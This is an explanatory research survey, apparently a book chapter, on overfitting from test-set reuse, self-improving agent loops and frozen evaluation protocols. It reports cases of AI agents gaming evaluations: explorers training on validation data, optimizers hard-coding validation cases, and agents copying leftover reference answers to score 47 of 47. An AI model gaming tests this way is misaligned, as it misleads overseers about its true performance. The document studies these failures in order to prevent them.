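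Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that the number of looks needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers, or classes. When there are a thousand classes, learning that an answer is wrong reveals almost nothing about the right one. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions lacks this protection because ruling out one answer reveals the other. They also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose, starting from a good classifier and letting the attack choose only between the classifier's most likely answers for each image. Their best attack gained about 3% with 5,000 looks.

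Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' habits protect them from overfitting. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model beats the previous best by a clear margin is in effect running the Ladder by hand. This would explain why honest competitors overfit so little, and why the Higgs team, which tuned for small gains, overfitted more.

### Can a winning strategy fit into 32 tokens?

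Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the result is often a handful of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a learning rate. If a competent colleague could rebuild the model from a few words, the model can't depend on many details of the validation set. This is hard to test on people because they can't forget what they have seen. A fresh language-model agent has no information about the earlier search beyond what its prompt contains.

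In the experiment, separate copies of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, played three roles. For up to several hundred rounds, the *explorer* edited training code, trained models and received a validation score for each one. The *compressor* read the explorer's records and described the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The *reproducer* trained its own model using this description and the training data, without the validation data or any of the explorer's code.

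The eight datasets covered census incomes, synthetic gene measurements, the sentiment of film reviews, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modeling and predicting which of two replies people prefer. Each time the explorer reached a new best validation score, the researchers saved a checkpoint and had its strategy compressed and reproduced. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the other was on CIFAR-10. The number of successes was the same when the compressed strategy was allowed 64 tokens. One language-modeling strategy with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

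The 5% criterion is lenient on some tasks. On film reviews, reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1% accuracy on held-out data, and the best model from the one-bit runs had a validation accuracy of 94.3%, so a blank prompt would have counted as reproducing that model. The same is true of the census data, where a blank prompt gave 79.2% and the best one-bit model reached 81.9%. The gene data are better evidence, because a blank prompt gave 61.8% and the best one-bit model reached 74.9%.

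The formal guarantee for 32-token prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, counting every possible prompt gives a bound of about 20 points. This bound applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues say it is loose because the compressor uses only a tiny part of the possible strings. The explorers' scores on validation data and unseen data stayed close on all eight datasets, which is more direct evidence that they didn't overfit.

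The researchers then restricted what the explorer could see. Explorers under the one-bit ladder did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better, on unseen data from all eight datasets, with three runs in each condition. On the five classification tasks, the validation–test gap was between 0.0 and 1.9 points, within the guaranteed intervals. These results suggest that agents can do without exact scores when the improvements worth finding are large.

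If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, then gains that come from overfitting should fail to reproduce. To check this, the researchers made overfitting easy by telling explorers to maximize validation accuracy by any means and giving them the validation examples. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

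At all 38 of these checkpoints, reproducers working from 128-token prompts failed to match the validation result. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, a false alarm rate of 9%. So the test caught every inflated result, but the inflation was large and came from training directly on the validation data. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a gain of two or three points built up through many small choices, which is the kind of overfitting a careful team is more likely to have.

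### When the reassurance applies

Most of the reassuring results come from large datasets. In Bertran and colleagues' main experiments, every validation set had at least 5,000 examples. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study that often found that performance fell from validation to test data, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. They also cite a study of 118 datasets in which overtuning was a serious problem when data were scarce. Agents that optimize on a few dozen tasks have far fewer examples than the benchmarks that have proved robust.

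Overfitting also depends on what information the optimizer has and what its goal is. A model that was given only scores didn't overfit, but the same model overfitted heavily when it was given the examples and told to raise the score. Both changes were made at once, so we can't say how much each contributed. The support assistant's developers are somewhere in between, because they read individual failures but want to help customers rather than win a competition.

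A third limit is that benchmarks have mostly preserved rankings, not scores. Someone could have trusted the old ImageNet test set to choose between two classifiers, but if they needed 80% accuracy on new photographs, they would have picked the top model, which scored 82.9% on the old set, and got 72.2%. That drop probably had little to do with adaptive reuse, but it would still have misled them. All of these benchmarks also had fixed labels or a fixed numerical measure of error, so their survival is no evidence about scores from a language-model judge.

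### Test items in the training data

A test set can also fail because its items were in the training data. This is called *contamination*, and it can inflate a model's score on the first run, whereas the effect of adaptive reuse builds up with each look at the scores. Language models are particularly at risk because companies train them on huge collections of text that may include published benchmarks.

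Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and would get 70% of new questions right. Its expected score on the benchmark is 73%. Splitting the benchmark at random into validation and test halves won't reveal the memorization, because each half contains about 50 memorized questions and the model scores about 73% on both. A small validation–test gap is therefore evidence against overfitting through reuse but not against contamination.

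Limiting feedback doesn't help either if information about the held-out data enters the system another way. The reusable holdout and both ladders restrict only what developers learn from scores, and their guarantees assume there is no other source. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments. They banned pretrained models on ImageNet so that the explorer had to train from scratch, but the explorer itself was a language model that might have seen some of the datasets. They give two reasons to doubt that this mattered much: the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the prompt became very short. They add that data collected after the model's training cutoff would be a more direct test.

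## Agents that rewrite themselves, and how much the optimizer should see

Bertran and colleagues' overfitting experiment does not show whether an optimizer with honest instructions overfits just because it can read the validation cases. Many self-improving agents have honest instructions and can read their validation cases.

In such an agent, one language model rewrites the harness around another model, or the script that trains it. A validation set scores each rewrite, and the next round usually builds on the winner. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, built a loop of this kind for answering questions about videos. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at video frames and answers, and its weights never change. The harness decides which frames it sees, which tools it can call and whether it checks its first answer. Each round works as follows:

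1. The optimizer, Claude Opus 5, opens a folder with the code, scores and detailed records of all earlier versions, its own notes, and the validation videos and questions.
2. It writes three new versions of the harness.
3. A program runs each version once on the whole validation set and adds the results to the folder.
4. The version with the highest validation score so far becomes the champion, which later versions have to beat.

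In one run of 50 rounds, validation accuracy rose 8.5 points, from 66.2% to 74.7%. On 2,250 test questions, the final harness scored 68.4% and the starting one 63.4%, so only 5.0 points of the gain carried over to new questions. The final harness still matched the best hand-designed method in the comparison while showing the model 38.7% fewer frames.

### What goes into a validation verdict

Lin and colleagues call a new version's validation score minus the champion's score a *verdict*. To explain why verdicts mislead, they first split each score into three parts:

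validation score = accuracy on new cases + fit + noise

*Fit* is an advantage that a version has only on the validation cases, because the optimizer learned something about them. *Noise* is the luck of which cases happen to be in the set. The champion's noise is positive on average because of selection bias, and Lin and colleagues call this average the *champion inflation*. Subtracting the champion's score from the new version's score gives

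verdict = true gain + difference in fit − champion inflation + remaining noise

Only the true gain carries over to new cases. Champion inflation is subtracted because a champion that scored well by luck makes every challenger look worse than it is.

Suppose a language model takes over revising the support assistant's prompt, still with 200 validation conversations, and writes two new versions (the figures are invented, in percentage points):

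| | Champion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on new conversations | 68.0 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| Fit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Noise | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Validation score | 71.0 | 70.5 | 72.0 |

If the champion's noise equals its average, the verdict on version A is 1.0 + 0.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the verdict on version B is −0.5 + 2.5 − 1.0 + 0.0 = +1.0. The loop rejects A, which is better than the champion, and promotes B, which is worse. B's extra fit could come from a sentence about a recalled kettle that five of the 200 validation customers complained about and hardly anyone else owns. Rerunning both versions on the same conversations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because B would do well on the kettle complaints each time.

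### Three levels of feedback

Lin and colleagues measured how much fit comes from reading the validation cases by keeping the loop the same and varying only what the optimizer could see. They used LongVideoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about moments in long videos. At the lowest level, the optimizer saw the model's answer to each question, whether it was right, and counts such as the number of frames and tool calls. At the middle level, it also saw the questions, the answer options and full records of the model's work. At the highest level, it could also look at the video frames. Each level had nine runs, three for each of three validation set sizes, and each run had 30 rounds with three versions per round.

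Within a run, validation scores differ between versions because of true gain, fit and noise. The researchers estimated the share of each:

1. The true-gain share is how many points of test accuracy go, on average, with one extra point of validation accuracy.
2. The noise share comes from splitting the validation questions into random halves and seeing how much a version's two scores disagree.
3. The fit share is whatever remains.

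| What the optimizer sees | Mean validation–test gap | True gain | Fit | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and counts | 2.0 points | 54% | 31% | 16% |
| Also questions and records | 2.9 points | 35% | 51% | 14% |
| Also video frames | 3.2 points | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Harnesses that people wrote without seeing the validation data had a gap of about zero. More feedback made the scores a worse guide to accuracy on new questions, though it didn't make them noisier. A one-point lead on validation shrank to about half a point on test data at the lowest feedback level and to 0.3 points at the highest.

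Only the contrast between the lowest and highest levels is robust. The order of neighboring levels can reverse when the researchers leave out one validation set size, and the intervals around the mean gaps overlap. The final harnesses averaged 66.5% on test data at the lowest level and 65.7% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment is better evidence that detailed feedback inflates validation scores than that it produces worse systems.

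A filter rejected any code with a large lookup table, so the optimizers didn't fit the questions by copying answers. But optimizers that could read the questions quoted validation questions in their code more often than chance would predict, 1.55 times as often at the middle level and 1.27 times at the highest. Nearly all the quotations were in comments about the cases that had prompted a design choice, much as failed conversations prompted the support assistant's sentence about refunds. Optimizers at the highest level quoted validation questions even with written instructions for avoiding overfitting.

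Hiding the questions doesn't remove fit altogether. Lin and colleagues use a bound from information theory under which a version with an expected gap of g points on n validation cases must carry at least

2n(g/100)²/ln 2

bits of information about those cases. For the selected versions, this comes to about 3 bits at the lowest level and 6 at the highest. Even the lowest level of feedback includes a right-or-wrong result for each of at least 446 questions, which leaves plenty of room for overfitting. One-bit feedback is much stricter.

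### Noisy verdicts and abandoned ideas

The loop can go wrong even without overfitting to the evaluator, because the measured change in score gets noisier when an edit affects more answers. If an edit changes whether d of n answers are correct, the standard error is roughly 100√d/n points. On 450 questions, the median edit changed 10 answers (a standard error of 0.7 points) when the optimizer could edit only the selection of frames, and 50 answers (1.6 points) when it could edit the whole harness. Editing the whole harness also spread the same number of trials over more kinds of change. Lin and colleagues estimate that a run's chance of detecting a real one-point gain fell from 45% with frame selection alone to 14% with the whole harness.

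The optimizer nevertheless treated single results as final. It built on about 77% of the versions that beat the champion but only 8% of the others. Of the abandoned versions that had test scores, 37% beat the champion on test data. In one run, a version that used more frames won by ten validation questions. In another run with the same settings, a similar version lost by ten, and the optimizer wrote in its notes that the idea was "MINED OUT". The champion in that run never used more than 16 frames. Over 12 runs, champions that moved to more frames averaged 67.6% on test data, compared with 64.9% for those that stayed near 16.

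As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose giving the optimizer only the lowest level of feedback and organizing the search in stages. In a warm-up, some versions must remove one mechanism or change how heavily the harness uses it, regardless of earlier verdicts. The optimizer then develops each mechanism in a separate branch. Each branch gets three trials, the more promising half of the branches get up to fifteen, and at most three branches go forward. Finally, the loop tests every combination of the surviving changes and refines them together.

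Across four video benchmarks, with three runs each, the mean test score rose from 54.8 to 58.2, and the validation–test gap fell from 4.95 to 3.08 points. Part of the improvement comes from using more computation on each question. On one benchmark, the new harnesses gave the model 106 frames per question, compared with 55 before. When both methods were limited to the same number of frames, the gain fell from 3.4 points to 1.7. The change in the gap also varied widely between benchmarks. It shrank from 5.7 points to 1.3 on a streaming-video benchmark, but grew from 3.6 to 3.8 on LongVideoBench, where the feedback experiment took place.

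People can overfit in this loop too. In one variation, a researcher read the warm-up results and then chose which parts of the harness to develop. The resulting systems scored higher on validation data than systems with the parts fixed in advance (75.9% versus 75.0%), but lower on test data (68.2% versus 70.1%).

### Tuning on twenty examples

Validation sets of several hundred questions are large by the standards of this field. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested a loop that used only 20. Their agent answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each round, the optimizer changed either how the agent selected paragraphs or what it stored in memory, and the loop kept the change if the score rose on a fixed set of 20 examples. The optimizer also based its proposed changes on those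 20 examples.

The validation score rose by an average of 24.4 points over five runs. The gain on 100 test questions peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the test score was 2.2 points below where it had started.

One accepted change shows how this can happen. The agent had failed a validation question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so the optimizer stored the question in memory with its correct answer and sources. The agent then got that question right. But the memory also came up for other questions that shared a word with it, such as "album", and when it did, the agent kept fewer paragraphs. On a test question about a South Korean band's debut album, the agent lost the paragraph about who had formed the band. The change lowered the test score from 54.6% to 48.0%, with 13 questions getting worse and none better.

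Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, looked for similar damage when new tasks arrive. They had three optimizers each improve a command-line agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, tested the improved agents on those tasks plus ten new ones, and then let each optimizer continue on all 22. The optimizers were GEPA, which rewrites prompts after studying failures; Meta Harness, which edits code; and a product of the researchers' own company, RELAI, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

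| | 12 tuned tasks | All 22, before further tuning | All 22, after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI's optimizer | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase, mostly with lessons about particular tasks, so overfitting could plausibly explain why it fell below the original agent. But each agent tried each task only twice, and GEPA trailed the original agent on the 22 tasks by just one trial out of 44. The middle column mixes tuned tasks with new ones. The published percentages imply that on the ten new tasks, Meta Harness passed 14 of 20 trials, RELAI's optimizer 13, the original agent 10 and GEPA 7. So RELAI's overall lead in that column comes from the tasks it was tuned on, and differences of a few trials between the others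 could easily be chance. The last column contains no unseen tasks, so GEPA's recovery there could be further overfitting.

### Gates that ask for more evidence

Most of these loops accept any version with a higher validation score. Gao and colleagues replace this greedy rule with a statistical test that limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by at least a set tolerance. In their main experiments the limit is 30% and the tolerance is 10 points.

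The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the new version is at least 10 points worse than the current one. The evidence starts at 1, and both versions answer the same validation cases one at a time. With a bet of one half, the evidence changes after each case as follows:

- If only the new version is right, multiply the evidence by 1.61.
- If both are right or both are wrong, multiply it by 1.06.
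- If only the current version is right, multiply it by 0.5.

A tie counts slightly in favor of the new version because a version 10 points worse should lose more often than it wins. If the new version is that bad, the expected evidence never exceeds 1, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The loop accepts the version once the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the error probability allowed for that round. With 30 rounds and equal shares of the 30% limit, α is 1% in the first round and the threshold is 100. Later thresholds fall as the number of accepted changes grows, since the limit applies to a proportion of them. A language model can also assign a larger share of the limit to changes that look promising.

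The rule would have stopped at least some bad changes. In one run on programming problems, the greedy loop accepted a change that did better on four of 40 validation problems, worse on two and the same on 34. The validation score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, but the test score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. Even if all four improvements counted as full wins, the evidence would come to

1.61⁴ × 1.06³⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 11

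which is far below the first-round threshold of 100. (The calculation uses the unrounded factors.) Reaching 100 on 40 cases with no losses takes six wins, a 15-point improvement. The actual gate is a little more complicated. It averages four bet sizes and asks for more evidence when validation cases have been used before.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks with two models each. The share of accepted changes that failed to improve the test score was 45.6% under the greedy rule and 2.8% under the new gate. The largest drop in test score during a run averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and less than 0.1 under the new gate. But the final gains were close, at 24.8 points for the new gate and 23.6 for the greedy rule, and the greedy rule gained more in two of the six settings. A greedy loop accepts many harmful changes, but it also accepts more of the helpful ones,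 which can offset the damage. The case for a gate is therefore stronger when people use the agent while it is being improved, because they experience every drop.

The guarantee is also weaker than the results, because it allows any number of losses smaller than 10 points. When the researchers set the tolerance to zero in one setting, the gate accepted nothing. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing validation cases inflates scores, and the researchers have no way to estimate the right correction from data. They also gave the starting agents deliberate flaws, which made large improvements easy to find and prove. One agent, for example, had instructions to answer every question with the first article title it saw. Ursekar and colleagues found that gains shrink quickly as the starting harness gets better. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, optimizers closed 31% of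 the distance to a perfect score when they started from a stub that did nothing, but only 2% when they started from a working research agent. A gate that requires a 15-point improvement would accept few changes to an agent like the second one.

### Research agents with hidden labels

Agents that write training scripts face the same problem. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle competitions. An agent may try many solutions in a day, and it usually submits the one with the best validation score. Researchers can measure how much this choice lowers the test score by comparing the submission with the solution that has the best hidden test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which choosing by test score increased the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. An agent that looked at the test results before choosing could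 report this gain as its own, though only part of it would reflect better choices and the rest would be selection bias, this time on the test set.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that the size of this difference depends on how the agent works. When a program launched separate attempts and kept the best, choosing by validation score lowered the result on the competition leaderboards by 6.8 percentile points. When one agent worked continuously for 24 hours, it lowered the result by 1.9 points. They suggest that a single agent reuses its own validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare.

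Hambardzumyan and colleagues built this consistency into their system. They divide the labeled data once, at random, into three parts. The agent trains its models on 80% and can examine that part freely. A separate program scores every solution on another 10%, whose labels the agent never sees, and returns only the score. They use the last 10% only to choose the final submission. The agent's average position rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, whereas earlier agents had often stopped improving within a day.

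Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their ablations that what earlier work had called overfitting was noise in the evaluation, not memorization of the data. Agents in earlier systems often reported their own scores, sometimes from buggy code, and different solutions could be scored on different random splits. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' results on video harnesses. They used a fixed split and a separate scoring program, which rules out those sources of noise, and still found substantial fit when the optimizer could read the validation questions.

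### Does the optimizer need the details?

The main argument against restricting feedback is that an optimizer needs information about how a system failed in order to fix it. The support assistant's developers could not have learned from a score of 61% that the assistant was promising refunds. Running an agent on hundreds of cases is also expensive, and an optimizer that gets more information from each run needs fewer runs. Systems such as Meta Harness give the optimizer full records for these reasons.

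The video experiments tested this directly on LongVideoBench, with 446 validation questions. Optimizers given only outcomes and counts produced harnesses with 66.9% test accuracy. Optimizers given everything reached 65.4%, and the best hand-written harness reached 62.1%. With three runs per condition, the 1.5-point difference could be chance, but restricted feedback clearly didn't prevent improvement. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 5 already has a lot of knowledge about how to search a video. Restricted feedback may work less well when the task depends on facts the model lacks, such as a particular company's refund policy.

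Ursekar and colleagues offer weaker evidence in the same direction. On all four tasks in their benchmark, optimizers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation results tended to gain less. The optimizers requested full records only 21 times, in 7 of 180 runs. But an optimizer may read more because it is making little progress, and every optimizer could see short summaries of how each development case had gone, which may have contained most of what it needed.

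An optimizer can get detailed feedback without reading the validation cases if the details come from other data. Ursekar and colleagues give the optimizer full records from a development set but only an average score on the validation set, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues do something similar with their 80% and 10% splits. The optimizer can still overfit to the average score, but it cannot write a rule for a particular validation case.

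The support company could easily adopt this arrangement because it has 5,000 training conversations. If it keeps a few hundred of them out of fine-tuning, the optimizer can run the assistant on those and read every failure, and it would probably find the refund promises there too. From the 200 validation conversations, the optimizer would then get only a pass rate for each version.

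## What has to be frozen, and when

The support assistant's pass rate on the 200 unseen conversations depends on its weights, prompt and hand-over threshold, and also on the code that reads the replies, the judge that marks them and the rule that turns the marks into a percentage. Developers who adjust any part of the scoring after seeing a test score can raise the score, just as they could by editing the prompt again.

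The developers therefore have to freeze the measurement as well as the system, from before the first test score until they report the result. In doubtful cases, they can ask whether a part would be the same if the random split had put a different 200 conversations in the test set. If every part would be the same, the test score has no selection bias.

The FDA, which approves medical devices in the US, calls a model *locked* if it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. This is different from being frozen for a test. Developers can swap one locked model for another after a bad test, and a frozen system may choose its words partly at random, in which case it isn't locked. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, notes that a locked AI can still perform differently if its user moves the threshold, and gives tuberculosis screening at airports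 as an example.

For a system like the support assistant, the checklist is as follows:

| What to freeze | How it could change after a test score |
|---|---|
| Weights | Someone loads a later checkpoint |
| Prompts, with any examples in them | Someone rewords an instruction after reading a failed reply |
| Thresholds | The hand-over threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.65 |
| Normalization statistics (averages that put inputs on a common scale) | The code recomputes the average message length from the test messages |
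| Decoding settings (how the model picks its words) | Someone lowers the randomness |
| Tools and their versions | The search tool finds help pages written since the validation runs |
| Stored memory | The assistant saves one test conversation and retrieves it in another |
| Harness code, with its error handling | A new parser accepts replies that used to fail |
| The judge's model, rubric and output format | Someone softens a criterion that too many replies failed |
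| The metric | The developers switch from pass rate to average rating |
| The analysis plan | They leave out conversations in which a tool timed out |

Error handling is easy to overlook. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the harness silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

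The judge's output format matters too. When Wahi made a judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more exact matches among 54 code repositories, so some of the gain may be luck.

Freezing the environment doesn't help if it contains the answers. Some of Wahi's agents could open files left over from earlier evaluations, and they scored 47 out of 47 by copying the reference answers. The same agent scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Losing the tools may explain part of the drop, but the agents had also passed a case by giving an incorrect reference answer that they would not have reached through honest analysis.

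### The protocol in order

1. **Seal the test data.** Before the first adaptation step, the developers draw the 200 test conversations and put them where neither they nor an optimizer can open them. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, makers of medical AI should also leave the test data uncleaned and control who has access. If the data are ordered in time, the test cases should come from a later period than the validation cases.
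2. **Record the baseline.** They save a complete copy of the starting system and its validation score, but don't run it on the test data yet.
3. **Adapt on validation data**, for as many rounds as they like.
4. **Choose one version**, using validation data alone. If they take two finalists to the test and keep the better one, the test has become part of the selection.
5. **Fix and fingerprint everything on the checklist.** A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different string. The developers can lodge the strings with someone outside the team.
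6. **State the comparison in advance.** For example, the measure is the new version's pass rate minus the old one's under blind human ratings, missing replies count as failures, and the developers will claim an improvement only if the 95% interval excludes zero.
7. **Run the old and new versions once on identical inputs.** "Once" can include several replies per conversation if step 6 gives the number.
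8. **Report whatever comes out.**

In *Gubernaut*, Sharma (2026) followed much of this order when testing a controller that tracks how hostile a conversation has been and tells a chat model when to stay calm. Sharma wrote down the pass criteria before each run and gave four chat models the same scripted provocations with and without the controller. Sharma generated the replies once, fingerprinted them, and then had all four models judge them. To pass, the controller had to make the replies calmer in every pairing of a chat model with a judge. It did so in 15 of 16 pairings, and Sharma reported that it had missed the criterion. Outsiders can rejudge the saved replies but can't repeat the test, because the scripts and some of the controller's settings are private.

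Wahi's current system departs from step 7. It hides the test cases from the optimizer, but it records the test pass rate after every round and raises a warning if that rate doesn't rise with the training pass rate. This is harmless as long as nobody stops the run or reverses an edit because of the warning. In the largest of these runs, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 test cases. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence, but the test gain amounts to only two cases.

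### Hard cases

After choosing a version, the developers may refit it on the training and validation data together, since 200 more conversations could help. They must decide how to do this beforehand and finish before the test, and the refitted model is the one they freeze. Refitting leaves no unused validation data, so they can't use early stopping and should set the number of training steps from the earlier runs. Only the test can show whether the refit went wrong. They may not test both the original and the refitted model and report the better one. After the test, they can fit the model once more on all the data and release it, but the 70% result applies only to the model they tested.

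Whether a sensitivity check on the test items is acceptable depends on how the developers use the results. Suppose they run five wordings of the frozen prompt on the 200 test conversations to see how much the wording matters. They can report the range alongside the result for the original wording. But if they adopt the best of the five, they have adapted the system to the test data and need new test conversations to evaluate it. If the five wordings were equally good, the best score would be too high by about 3.8 points on average with independent errors, and by 1.2 points with errors correlated at 0.9. Running the check on validation data would have avoided the problem.

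When developers find a bug after the test, what they may do depends on whether fixing it changes the assistant's replies. Suppose the scoring code counts "pass" but not "Pass", so 12 good replies count as failures. The developers may correct the code, rescore the saved replies of both versions and report the old and new figures. But if the harness was cutting off the ends of order numbers, so the assistant couldn't look orders up, fixing it changes the replies. That makes a new version, which needs new test data. Until then, the developers keep the original score and explain the bug.

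The freeze should be strict because people search for bugs when a score disappoints them and rarely when it pleases them, so the bugs they fix after a test will mostly be ones that lowered the score. A full rehearsal on validation data catches many bugs before the test. In a practice run, Sharma found that the evaluation code had been dropping one of the controller's inputs, even though the scores had met the criteria.

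A commercial model can change without the developers doing anything. If the provider updates the model behind the support assistant halfway through the test, the score comes from a mixture of two systems. The update isn't an adaptation step and causes no selection bias, because it doesn't depend on the test scores. But it can spoil the comparison if the old prompt ran before the update and the new prompt after it. The developers should request a dated model version where the provider offers one; only one of the four model names in Sharma's test includes a date. They should also alternate between the two prompts during the run, and send a few fixed validation messages before and after it to check whether the answers have shifted. If the model has changed, they should rerun both prompts. The same applies to a commercial judge, except that a new judge can mark the saved replies again.

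A system that fails a test can be revised and tested again, but the second test needs new data and the first result stays in the report. An early version of Sharma's controller failed because it responded to any strong emotion, so an attacker's apology made it more guarded. Sharma added a signal for hostile tone and retested the controller under the same criteria with newly worded apologies, and it passed. This was legitimate, though the second script had the same structure as the first, so it mainly tested whether the fix worked for other wordings. The final evaluation reused that script after two more revisions, when it was no longer new.

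Even with fresh data for each test, repeated attempts make it more likely that a team will pass by chance. A useless change with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the team made.

The last hard case is a controller whose internal state changes while its weights or rules do not. Sharma's controller updates a number called arousal after every message:

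arousal ← arousal + g · I · max(0, −v) − d

Here, I is the message's emotional intensity from 0 to 1, v is its tone from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly), and g and d are constants. The controller also keeps the result within fixed limits. With invented values of 0.4 for g and 0.1 for d, a very hostile message with an intensity of 0.9 raises arousal by 0.26, and a friendly one lowers it by 0.1.

This controller is frozen if its formula, constants and starting value are fixed, because arousal responds to the messages and not to anyone's scores. It should also be reset to its starting value before each test conversation. Otherwise the result depends on the order of the conversations, and they no longer count as independent cases. By contrast, a system that stores the correct answers to test cases in memory is learning during the test, because it uses test results to change later decisions.

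### Testing a system that keeps learning

Some systems are meant to keep learning after release. In an early discussion paper, the FDA noted that the medical AI software it had approved was typically locked before sale, but that a continuously learning algorithm may later give different outputs for the same inputs. A frozen test of such a system measures a version that may exist only until the next update, which is one argument for testing the learning procedure instead.

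Statisticians have a method for this, called *prequential* evaluation, from "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out the approach. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, describe the idea as turning a method of inference into a forecasting system and judging it by its one-step-ahead forecasts. The system handles each case in three steps:

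1. It makes a prediction before it has the outcome.
2. The evaluator records the error.
3. The system learns from the outcome and moves on to the next case.

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the prequential error after i cases as the average loss so far:

P(i) = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lᵢ)/i

This score avoids the problem of adaptive reuse, even though the system adapts to every case, because each case is used as a test only once, on a version fixed before the case's outcome arrived. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences of this kind therefore gives the same bound as for a single fixed system. After 1,000 cases, the average error is within 4.3 percentage points of its expected value with 95% confidence, even if the system changed 1,000 times.

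That expected value is an average over all the versions that took part. Suppose the support assistant learns from each conversation and its true pass rate rises steadily from 60% to 80% over 1,000 conversations. The prequential pass rate will be about 70%, while frozen tests of the first and last versions would give about 60% and 80%. To estimate current performance, Gama and colleagues recommend giving recent cases more weight. One way is to average over a sliding window, such as the last 200 conversations, which would give 78% here. Another is to use a fading factor, which multiplies the weight of every earlier case by a number such as 0.999 each time a new case arrives.

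If a system keeps learning after deployment, a frozen test understates its performance when the updates help and overstates it when they do harm. The test can also overstate performance when customers' problems change afterward. Prequential evaluation detects the effects of both the updates and the changing problems, but only after they have begun.

The method is also harder to use when outcomes arrive late. If the company has to wait a week to learn whether a customer writes again, it can use the current version to score a week's conversations before that version learns from them. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) calls this the interleaved chunks approach.

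Neighboring cases may also resemble each other too much. Hammoud, Prabhu and Lim (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found that classifiers that didn't use the images could score very well on the next few samples by exploiting patterns in the order of the labels. If nine out of ten labels are the same as the one before, repeating the last label gives 90% accuracy. The researchers propose testing on samples slightly further in the future, where these patterns are gone.

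Prequential evaluation also requires freezing. Developers need to fix the update rule, the learning rate and the timing of updates before the test stream begins. If they replay the same 1,000 conversations with ten learning rates and report the best result, they introduce selection bias again, this time through the choice of procedure.

The FDA now has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change in it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer must then make the changes exactly as planned.

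### An experiment with self-updating models

Validating each update matters most when a system learns from its own output. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, studied language models that keep training while in use. Each run began with about 8,000 tokens from a real book, and the model then wrote its own text, up to a total of about 130,000 tokens. It took one training step on each chunk of roughly 1,000 tokens. A control model also generated and read its own text but discarded the updates. At intervals, the researchers measured how well both models predicted later passages from the real book, then restored the models to their earlier state so the measurement couldn't affect the run.

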